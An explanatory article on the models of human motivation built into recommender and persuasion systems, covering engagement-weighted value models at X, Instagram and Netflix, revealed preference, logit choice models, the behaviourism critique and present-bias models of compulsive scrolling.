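# Models of human motivation in recommender and persuasion systems

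## What recommender and persuasion systems have to assume about people

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. A persuasion system is software designed to change what people believe or do, such as a health app that prompts its user to take a walk, an advert aimed at a narrow group, or a chatbot that argues a case. Both need a user model, which is the set of assumptions and variables the software uses to represent a person. A recommender needs a rule for judging which of millions of videos a given viewer would want, and a health app needs an account of why its user is inactive. Sometimes designers take these assumptions from psychology or economics and state them openly. Often nobody has stated them, and an outsider can only infer them from the quantity the software is designed to increase.

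### How a recommender picks the next video

*Facebook Reels AI system*, a public document that Meta updated in June 2026, describes four steps for choosing which reels (short videos) to play next. The system first gathers reels from accounts the person follows, reels similar to ones they recently interacted with, and reels from accounts similar to those. A lightweight model then narrows the pool to between 10 and 100. Other models predict how the person would respond to each reel, such as how long they would watch and whether they would finish it, like it, hide it or ask to see less of the same. Finally, the system turns the predictions into one score per reel and plays the reels in order of score. The app records what the viewer does and uses that record in the next round of predictions.

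Recommenders narrow the pool of items early because full prediction takes a lot of computation. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a comparative history of software that acts for its users, note that the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, too many for one ranking model to evaluate at every request. *OneMall* (2026), a paper on the shopping recommender of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes how the work is usually split between two models. The retrieval model processes facts about the user and facts about the item separately. The ranking model also uses facts about the pair, such as whether the user recently clicked on items with the same tag, which makes its predictions far more accurate. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of what recommenders do to personal authenticity, describes two further stages: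 moderation, which removes or flags content that breaks the platform's rules, and re-ranking, which breaks up runs of posts by the same creator.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Its recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, so the platform gets a response of some kind to every one. The scores come from a formula that engineers call a value model, which weights each predicted user action according to the platform's business goals.

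### Persuasion systems and A/B tests

A persuasion system's designers first choose the behaviour they want, such as walking, saving or buying. The software then selects a message, a moment or a style of appeal that might bring it about. The system may predict, act and record much as a recommender does, but it tries to change what a person does, while a recommender, at least as its builders describe it, looks for items that fit what the person already wants.

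Companies commonly choose between versions of either kind of system with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to version A or version B, then compares the groups on a measure such as hours watched per day. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. The method is sound, but it shows only how the versions affect the chosen measure during the test period.

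The Chinese platform tested persuasion this way inside its own recommender, using short videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For eight days in spring 2022, it changed the ranking for a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant to the reminder videos' scores until one appeared in the user's feed. In the sample that Luo and colleagues analysed, 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Late-night use among treated users rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The rise in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

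Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. When the reminders exposed this appetite, the recommender learned from it and changed the feed. Randomisation establishes that the reminders increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. It consists of patterns in the logs, such as a growing share of celebrity entertainment in treated users' feeds. The campaign failed at its purpose, yet a company that compared the two versions on hours watched would have judged it a success and kept it.

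### Signals, engagement and utility

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a service records and treats as a sign of liking, such as a click, a purchase or a finished video. A stated preference is what people say they want or like in a rating, a survey or an instruction. Facebook collects stated preferences through its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar posts.

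Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard reasons: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never interacted with an item may never have seen it. The line between explicit and implicit feedback is also unclear. That paper counts a "like" as explicit, whereas *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) counts it as implicit. The latter's interviews with 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin also showed that some people try to influence what the algorithm recommends. They deliberately click on posts to get more of the same, or skip quickly past what they dislike to get less of it. A recommender that treats every click as spontaneous will misinterpret this behavior.

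According to *Sequence-aware item recommendations for multiply repeated user-item interactions* (2023), recommenders in the early 1990s relied heavily on ratings and reviews. People were reluctant to supply these, and *A Connection-Centric Survey of Recommender Systems Research* attributes the turn to implicit methods, which rely on behaviour, to that reluctance. Instead of asking for ratings, an early system called PHOAKS treated the web addresses that people often cited in Usenet discussion groups as their recommendations.

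Once systems relied mainly on behaviour, people began to argue about which behaviour to count. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched its main target from click-through rate (the share of people shown a video who click on it) to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations. The first is that targeting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that a video was worth watching. The second is that watch time converts more directly into advertising. Both can be true, and researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or only absorption.

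*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measures how much a service loses by not asking people what they expect to like. It uses data from MovieLens, a film-rating site whose homepage invited members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts. But when they did guess and then rated the film at least a day later, their guesses correlated 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the information available to the recommenders cut the squared error of prediction by 26%.

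The recommenders did better at ranking one member's films, where the trained ones were statistically level with the member, and on old films with many ratings, where they matched or beat the member. The sample is also small and unusual, with 551 guesses from 277 people who answered a prompt most members ignored and later rated the film. At least for people like these, behaviour and past ratings leave out something the person knows.

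Engagement is measured activity on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on designs that reduce division, says that engagement is often an effective proxy for what people want, but that selecting for it can encourage misleading, sensational or addictive material. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) similarly says that platforms choose engagement signals as indicators of value, but that these signals never match value in every case.

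In economics, utility is a number standing for how good an outcome is for a person, but engineers use the word more loosely. *SurvEval* (2026), a method for judging whole lists of recommendations, equates a list's utility with the total engagement it would probably generate. In the advertising system of *OneRanker* (2026), utility combines the probability that the user responds with the value of the response to the advertiser, so part of the number measures the advertiser's benefit rather than the user's. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) defines the task as ranking items by how likely each is to be the user's next interaction, which does not imply that the user benefits.

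### Two meanings of reinforcement

"Reinforcement" also changes meaning between disciplines. Psychologists use it to describe how the viewer learns, and engineers use it to describe how the software learns. In psychology, reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. A viewer who swipes and lands on a very funny clip becomes a little more likely to swipe again. In engineering, reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect more of a number called the reward. The software plays a clip, receives perhaps one point for each minute watched, and adjusts its later choices.

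Engineers borrowed the term "reinforcement" from the study of animal learning. An app's clips can reinforce a viewer's habits while its software learns from how long the viewer watches, but either process can happen without the other. A feed sorted by date can reinforce the habit of checking it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm can serve viewers whose habits never change.

### Three ways for a theory to enter the software

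The designers of the video app may include a theory of motivation as an explicit variable. They could score each viewer on openness to experience, a personality trait, and show more unfamiliar clips to viewers with high scores, on the theory that open people enjoy variety. The scores would then have their own column in a database, so anyone with access could check whether the column improves the predictions and delete it if it doesn't.

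A theory can also enter a system as a design rule, which a person writes and the machine applies. The sleep reminder followed such a rule. The system raised the reminder's score for viewers in the treatment group between one and five o'clock if no reminder had yet appeared. It didn't measure whether anyone wanted to sleep. The rule relied on the designers' belief that a friendly message from someone famous sends people to bed. Persuasion systems rely heavily on rules like this. One, drawn from the behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg, is to send a prompt when motivation and ability are high enough.

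The third route is an unstated assumption in the objective, and it is the hardest to notice. Suppose an app plays whichever clip has the longest predicted viewing time. Choosing clips this way assumes that more watching means more value to the viewer. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) helps show when such assumptions are made. In its case studies, platform staff first name an outcome they care about, then choose or train a metric to stand for it, and then use the metric to adjust recommendations. Staff make the psychological assumption when they settle on the metric, usually without recognizing it as psychology.

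Meta tells Facebook users that reels predicted to "provide more value for you" appear higher, and the predictions it lists are of behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, which covers the reel that follows the current one on Instagram, lists the chance that a person watches that reel for less than three seconds and the chance that they watch more of it than 95% of users who watched reels of the same length. The lists also cover explicit feedback, such as the chance that someone hides a reel or clicks "Interested" when offered the choice. But Meta publishes no weights with the lists, and some entries are ambiguous. A viewer who moves on to the next reel after watching one may be enjoying the session or may have had enough of that reel, and Meta does not say which interpretation its system uses.

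One app can contain all three, and they can contradict each other. In the sleep campaign, the rule was based on the assumption that viewers would take advice, but their watching counted in the ranking score as evidence of what they wanted, and the score took precedence over the rule.

### Recommenders that use psychology openly

Most recommenders learn from behavioural data without modelling the reasons behind the behaviour. *Psychology-informed Recommender Systems* (Lex, Kowald and colleagues, 2021) starts from this criticism and surveys the exceptions, grouped by branch of psychology.

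Cognition-inspired systems borrow models of mental processes such as memory and attention. One of the earliest recommenders, Grundy, described in 1979, asked readers to describe themselves in adjectives and assigned them to stereotypes in order to suggest books. Later systems use ACT-R, a general theory of the mind, to estimate how readily an item comes to a person's memory:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

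Here *n* is the number of times the person has used item *i*, *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the *j*-th use, and *d* sets how fast memory fades. With *d* at 0.5 and time in days, a song played yesterday and four days ago scores ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. A song played four times, all 100 days ago, scores ln(0.4), or about −0.92, so recent use outweighs frequent use in this case. One research group found that people's reuse of Twitter hashtags faded over time in roughly this way, and built a hashtag recommender on the equation.

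Personality-aware systems add scores for stable traits, most often the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores come from questionnaires of 10 or 44 items, or from software that infers them from posts and pictures. Designers use them mainly to recommend items to new users who have no history, and to decide how varied a list should be. Affect-aware systems work with shorter-lived states, which are either emotions (lasting seconds to minutes) or moods (lasting minutes to hours). Many place a state on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused, and look for items that suit it.

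Lex and colleagues give one chapter to human decision-making, including the influence of the first and last items in a list, and another to evaluation from the user's point of view, where they also discuss persuasion. They report that most systems simply add a personality score to an ordinary similarity score, and that little is known about how much personality affects the quality users perceive. Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, found that earlier surveys of emotion in recommenders lacked a classification grounded in psychology, and they want researchers to replace everyday words for feelings with more precise terms.

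## Behaviour taken as evidence of preference

A recommender that treats a like as a sign of what someone wants relies on an idea that economists developed to explain shopping. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to build a theory of demand from prices, budgets and purchases alone, without utility, because nobody could observe it. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B is also affordable. Samuelson postulated that the same shopper will never buy B when A is affordable. If the shopper follows this rule, an economist can say that the purchase revealed a preference for A over B, without asking about the shopper's state of mind.

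In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's recorded purchases do not contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of baskets, then those purchases maximise some utility function. His theorem brought back the idea of utility in a narrower sense, in which utility summarises consistent choices and need not measure pleasure.

Revealed preference loses much of this discipline when it is applied to feeds, where it becomes an assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Users pay no price per item, see only what the software shows them, and often keep watching videos they didn't actively choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) describes the pricing problem at Netflix, where subscribers pay one fee to watch whatever they like, so researchers have no price differences from which to work out how much subscribers value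 each title.

### Random utility and the logit model

People also choose differently on different evenings, and a theory of strict consistency has no room for that. Random-utility models add an element of chance. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, and in the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the version that researchers use most, the logit model. It splits the utility of option *i* into two parts:

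$$u_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*V<sub>i</sub>* is the part a modeller can predict, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is everything else, such as a passing mood or a friend's remark. The person takes whichever option has the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{V_k}}$$

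The sum covers every item on offer. The 1 stands for choosing none of them, an option whose predictable utility the modeller sets at zero. If there are two videos, with *V* = 1 and *V* = 0, the viewer picks the first about 58% of the time, the second 21% and neither 21%.

Researchers fit the formula by recording what people chose and finding the values of *V* that make those choices most probable. These values have no natural unit. A viewer offered a video with *V* = 2 and one with *V* = 1 picks the first about 2.7 times as often as the second, but the values don't imply that the first is twice as enjoyable.

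### From choices to a ranking score

A feed's ranking model usually predicts several actions at once, and one action doesn't exclude another, since a person can like a post and also reply to it. For each action the person has two options, to do it or not, and the logit formula shrinks to *p* = *e<sup>V</sup>* / (1 + *e<sup>V</sup>*). Engineers know this as the logistic function and commonly use it as the last step of a neural network that predicts clicks. The value model then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

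$$s = \sum_{j} w_j \, p_j$$

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 0.04 probability of a like and a 0.03 probability of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B ranks higher in the feed even though fewer people would like it.

A ranks higher if the weight for replies is below 3, and B ranks higher if it is above 3, so the order can change without any change in users' behaviour. In Samuelson's theory, the shopper's choices determine which basket ranks higher. In a value model, users' behaviour determines only the probabilities, and the company decides how many likes a reply is worth.

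### The formula X published

Outsiders can see more of this on X than on most platforms. The company, then called Twitter, released its weights and part of its code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. X released the code of a new system on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the system predicted 15 actions for each post, but X did not disclose the weights.

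The description X (2026) issued with its 15 May update lists the same 15 actions. Eleven are signs of interest: liking a post, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching the video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling on the post and following the author. The other four, which have negative weights, are marking the post "not interested" and blocking, muting or reporting. The prediction model learns from each user's history of such actions, and X says it has removed every hand-designed feature.

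Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of the working weights to 13 August. Social Media Today listed the main ones, rounded, from an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
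| Like | 0.5 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply counts for ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the invented example, so B would still outscore A, 0.17 to 0.10. But if the model also predicted a 1 in 2,000 chance that this viewer would report B, B's score would fall by 0.117 to 0.053, below A's.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through X's released code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, many people missed this, divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and according to notes in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the ranking.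 Each weight therefore combines X's opinion of how much an action matters with a correction for how often it happens, so the 20 for copying a link doesn't show that people value such posts 40 times as much as posts they like.

X also changes the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December, Mick reported that the weight on "not interested" had grown 29% in size, from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The change probably came from someone at X deciding that the feed would work better with the new setting, since users' dislike of unwanted posts can hardly have grown by 29% in under four months.

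Mick also reports that X now labels posts that appear to push people into replying and, by X's own description, doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this rule is on. If it is, X has accepted that a reply may show only that the author knew how to provoke one. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this against the live service, as commenters complained under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

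### Instagram and the habitual liker

*Baseline and Incremental*, published by Meta engineers in October 2026 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives Instagram Feed's value model as the same weighted sum, though the working version also multiplies some groups of terms. The predictions include whether the viewer will like, comment, save, reshare, visit the author's profile or follow, and how long they will spend on the post. Meta tunes the weights through live experiments to find the combination that most improves a few company-wide measures, rather than by asking people what a like means to them. The team relies most on sessions, or separate visits to the app. This again treats behaviour as revealed preference, with visits in place of likes. If people come back more often, the feed is presumably giving them more of what they want.

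The team then measured how much information a predicted like gives about the post. They sorted about 2.9 million predictions into ten bands, did the same with each viewer's past rate of liking, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two. The model was therefore largely predicting that people who like a lot of posts would like this one. The correlation was 0.51 for saves, 0.46 for comments and 0.15 for follows. The low figure for follows is hard to interpret because follows are rare and the viewer's recorded rate was zero in 71% of cases, which limits how high the correlation can go.

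When a ranking score adds up predicted probabilities, a viewer's habit of liking posts affects how much the like term changes the score. If one viewer likes 30% of posts and another likes 1%, a post that doubles the odds of a like for each of them raises the first viewer's probability from 0.30 to 0.46 and the second's from 0.010 to 0.020. The like term therefore raises the post's score about 16 times as much for the first viewer, although the odds doubled for both.

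Many researchers treat the habitual part, which Chen and colleagues call the baseline, as a bias and subtract it. The Instagram team separates it but keeps it, on the grounds that a habitual liker's likes are still real engagement and that a post almost everyone enjoys deserves a wide audience. Their formula gives each prediction two weights:

$$s = \sum_{j} \left[ w_j^{r} \, p_j + w_j^{i} \, \Delta_j \right]$$

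Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the ordinary prediction and *Δ<sub>j</sub>* measures how far the prediction for the post exceeds the baseline. In the simplest version, *Δ* is *p* − *b* when *p* is above the baseline *b*, and zero otherwise. The baseline can be the viewer's usual rate, the post's usual rate among all viewers, or the typical prediction among the posts competing for the same place. With two weights, engineers can find by experiment how much habit should count for each kind of action.

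They tested six such terms on live traffic, comparing feeds with neither part, each part alone, and both. Using both parts gave the best result on 11 of the 13 measures they had chosen in advance. For shares outside Instagram, where the baseline was the viewer's own habit, adding the second part raised those shares by 21% and sessions by 0.04%. The comparison somewhat favours the two-part version, because nobody retuned the weights for the one-part feeds. For likes, the action most tied to habit, the same correction has never produced a stable gain. The team suspects that years of tuning had already accounted for the habit, but has no direct evidence. All the outcomes are themselves behaviour, so the experiments cannot show whether people are glad that the correction brings them back slightly more often.

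### What the inference takes for granted

An analyst who infers a preference from a choice has to assume that the person had the preference before choosing, that it will still hold next time, and that it doesn't depend on the other options available. Psychologists have been finding exceptions to all three assumptions for half a century.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain this result away, but found it again in 1979 with real money at stake. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than consulting one they already have.

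A person can pass a consistency test with preferences that began from an arbitrary number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more, but the offers still followed a sensible order, with the better of two wines above the ordinary one. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects of this kind, so the size of the effect is in doubt, though the point about consistency doesn't depend on it.

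Films and videos raise a simpler problem, because people learn how much they value one only by watching it. Zielnicki and colleagues accept that this is true of Netflix's catalogue. A viewer who presses play reveals an expectation, which the poster, the placement and the recommendation itself have helped to form.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the assumption that preferences are stable, arguing in 1977 that tastes change much less than they seem to. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at hearing it, so each hour becomes more rewarding while the underlying taste stays the same. This argument is little help to an engineer, who has to predict tonight's choice whether or not tastes have changed. The Netflix model recalculates each viewer's tastes from everything they have watched so far, so a sports film can make a sports series more likely the next day.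 Determining whether the recommender itself caused the change is a separate and harder problem.

The logit formula relies on an especially strict form of the remaining assumption. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on those two, whatever else is on the screen. Suppose a viewer who always picks something is equally likely to choose a cooking clip or a football clip, and the app adds a second, nearly identical football clip. The formula then gives each clip a probability of one third, so the probability of choosing cooking falls from a half to a third. A real viewer who sees no difference between the football clips would presumably still choose cooking about half the time.

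Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) found that people choosing between two options were more likely to pick one of them when a third was added that was clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. A logit model with fixed values of *V* cannot produce this effect, because in such a model a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect mostly vanishes when people see pictures or try the products instead of comparing numbers. It may therefore be weaker in a feed of videos than in a table of phone contracts.

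X's engineers built their software on the assumption that a post's value is independent of its neighbours, for practical rather than psychological reasons. Their model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so the score stays the same from one batch to the next and the system can store it for reuse. Later steps adjust the scores for some of that context. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and another step penalises posts that are too similar to each other. Instagram's comparison of each post with its current competitors is a similar correction. Engineers evidently don't believe the assumption, but use it because it takes less computation to score posts separately and correct the scores later.

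### What a choice model can measure at Netflix

When recommendations steer what people watch, viewing records combine taste with placement. Zielnicki and colleagues try to separate the two with a logit model of about two million American subscribers and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. Each day, a subscriber watches one title or none. The predictable part of a title's utility is

$$V_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \sum_{r} \beta_{jr} \, \mathbb{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\}$$

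*B<sub>j</sub>* is a list of numbers describing title *j*. The model learns these numbers from viewing patterns instead of from labels such as genre or cast. *A<sub>it</sub>* describes what viewer *i* wants at time *t*, given their history. The product of the two is the taste part. The rest is a bonus for appearing in a prominent place: the large banner at the top of the homepage, the first 25 recommendations or the first 100. Netflix places titles where it expects them to do well, so simply comparing prominent titles with others would exaggerate the bonus. To correct for this, the researchers use the fact that Netflix's system also varies its recommendations partly at random to learn.

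Netflix checked the model against a five-week experiment that made some categories more prominent and others less so, in eight groups of about a million users each. The researchers measured how much of the audience for titles that lost prominence moved to each other title, and how much stopped watching. The model's estimates correlated 0.86 with the experimental results, which is good evidence that it captures how people substitute one title for another, despite its strict assumption about ratios. Viewers with different histories have different values of *V*, so across the whole audience similar titles still compete mainly with each other.

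The researchers used the model to estimate how engagement would change under other recommenders. Random recommendations would cut it by 16%, a list of the most popular titles by 12%, and the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4%. Recommending a title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance they watch it.

They also compared the viewers who receive a recommendation with an average viewer who doesn't, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts. Just over half arises because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% comes from that group's larger response to the recommendation, and only 7% from the effect it would have on anybody. The larger response follows largely from the model's formula, which gives everyone the same bonus for a given title and position. A bonus that triples the odds raises one viewer's chance of watching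 from 0.1% to 0.3% and another's from 1% to about 3%. The researchers warn that the model doesn't capture differences in how responsive people are.

The researchers also decline to say how much better off the recommendations make subscribers. A recommendation might work by telling people about a title they will enjoy, or just by putting it in front of them, and the bonus looks the same either way. The utility they estimate predicts choices well, but they do not treat it as a measure of welfare.

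### Ranking by engagement when the choices are well understood

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to show that better knowledge of people's choices would not by itself solve the problem. A platform recommends two items at a time, and the user picks one or leaves, exactly as the logit formula describes. Popular items have the same value for everyone, while niche items have a high value for a few fans and a negative value for everyone else. Engagement is the chance that the user picks something, and utility is the value of the best available option, including leaving.

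Suppose, using their formulas, that popular items are worth 1 to everyone, and that one user in a hundred is a fan who values niche items at 99, while everyone else values them at −1. If the platform shows two popular items, 84% of users pick something and average utility is 1.86. If it replaces one with a niche item, the chance of a pick falls to 76% for ordinary users and rises to nearly 100% for the fan. Overall engagement drops, so a platform that maximises it will never show niche items. But average utility rises to 2.38, because the fan's utility rises from about 2 to 99. Engagement can't reflect a gain that large because the chance of a pick can't exceed 100%.

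Besbes and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on users' choices rather than surveys. The platform shows one item of each type, then returns to showing only popular items once the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. Most users pass through the trial quickly. For a platform that values each period at 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%. A platform that values only the current period would lose 10.6% of its engagement, which may explain why a company that runs short tests would reject the policy.

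The 53.4% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for any real service. It depends heavily on the model's assumption that each fan gains more the rarer fans are, so that their total benefit never shrinks. The calculation also adds up utility across people, which Samuelson's theory doesn't justify. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, where the platform knew nothing in advance, the conflict appeared only when few enough users liked the niche items. These objections don't undermine the distinction between behaviour as evidence and behaviour as a target. The proposed policy learns about users entirely from their choices, and it does better because it uses those choices to find out what each person values instead of maximising how many they make.

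### The charge of behaviourism

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) called this approach behaviourism, after the school of psychology that studied what people and animals do and left aside what they think. They complained that people in the field preferred clicks to ratings, judged systems by A/B tests of user activity instead of asking users about their experience, and ignored what users said whenever it conflicted with what they did.

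The last complaint is the most serious. Ekstrand and Willemsen give two possible explanations for why someone might say one thing and do another. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow their behaviour. Or they may be unhappy with how they behave and want to change, in which case a recommender that follows their behaviour will reinforce what they want to stop. Records of behaviour look the same in both cases. Neil Hunt, then a senior Netflix executive, had acknowledged a similar problem in a 2014 talk, saying that the company's main measure, whether people watched, couldn't distinguish a viewer who was getting value from the service from one who was addicted to it. Models of self-control try to directly represent the conflict between how people behave and how they want to behave.

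The industry defends its use of behavioural data by arguing that it works better than explicit feedback. Ekstrand and Willemsen quote Xavier Amatriain, who had said from experience at Netflix and elsewhere that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They concede that clicks and views predict future behaviour very well, and that many applications improved when they relied on them. But a test of predicting future clicks favours past clicks, because both record the same kind of act. When the task was to predict film ratings instead, the MovieLens members' own guesses did better overall than the trained recommenders.

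The critics' own evidence is limited, since their paper argues from examples and reports no new experiment. They cite a news recommender called Buzzr, which gave more useful results when it drew on feeds users had subscribed to than when it searched more widely. They also list tasks for which past behaviour seems a poor guide, such as changing one's taste in music, eating better, or finding conference speakers whose perspectives earlier conferences had neglected. A defender could fairly answer that most people who open Netflix want a film for the evening and have no such goal.

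Ten years later, the platforms' formulas have moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. On X, users can tell the platform they are "not interested", and in August this signal had a weight 86 times that of a like, though partly because it is rare. But the value model treats this complaint like a click. It estimates from the user's past actions how likely they are to make it, multiplies that probability by a weight and adds the result to the score.

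## Users whose choices conflict with what they want

Ekstrand and Willemsen worried about users who are unhappy with how they behave and want to change. Economists have studied such people for decades, mostly as smokers, dieters and savers. Their usual explanation is present bias, the tendency to give a cost or benefit extra weight when it is immediate. In the version that David Laibson published in 1997, a person choosing on day *t* tries to maximise

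$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is what the person gains today and *u<sub>t+k</sub>* is what they gain *k* days later. The factor *δ* shrinks a gain by the same proportion for every day of delay. The factor *β*, which is less than 1, shrinks every gain that comes after today.

Suppose watching videos for an hour at bedtime gives a viewer pleasure worth 6 and tiredness worth −10 the next day, with *β* at 0.5 and *δ* at 1. At bedtime, *β* discounts only the tiredness, so the hour is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 and the viewer watches. A day earlier, the pleasure and the tiredness were both in the future, so *β* discounted both. The hour was then worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and the viewer planned to sleep.

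Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) distinguished naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who foresee that they won't. A sophisticated viewer may want a commitment device, such as an app that locks the phone at eleven.

A simpler model of the conflict splits the person in two. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) described a far-sighted planner and a doer who cares only about the moment. Later writers often use labels from psychology, system 1 for quick, impulsive decisions and system 2 for slow, reflective ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this split to model a person scrolling through a feed. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness when the guest hopes someone will take it away.

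### The length and value of a session

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well. It wants to maximise users' utility but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed. The user watches one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | Average value of an item to system 2, while system 2 is still interested |
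| *W* | Value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes |
| *q* | Probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested |
| *p* | Probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one automatically |

The paper's name for *p* is "moreishness". When an item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one before considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

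A session has two phases. In the first, which lasts an expected *L* items, system 2 is still interested. The user watches one item and with probability *q* is back at the start, so *L* = 1 + *qL*, which gives *L* = 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these items brings a benefit of *v* and a loss of *W*.

In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. Call the expected number of extra items *M*. With probability *p* the user watches one more and faces the same risk again, so *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), or *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). These items bring system 2 nothing, and each still costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives the expected session length *T* and the expected utility *S*:

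$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it is sophisticated, so it allows for the items that system 1 will add. If *E*[*S*] is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the results are:

| *p* | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
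|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would double in length, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the other numbers, if a platform can change only how moreish its content is (*p*), the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this to people who announce that they are deleting an account they have been using heavily.

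The model assumes that items don't depend on one another, that the platform doesn't adjust the feed during a session, and that past use doesn't alter the user's tastes. It also assumes that system 2 loses interest all at once, but when Kleinberg and colleagues tried a version in which interest fades gradually, the user behaved in much the same way.

### Why session data are ambiguous

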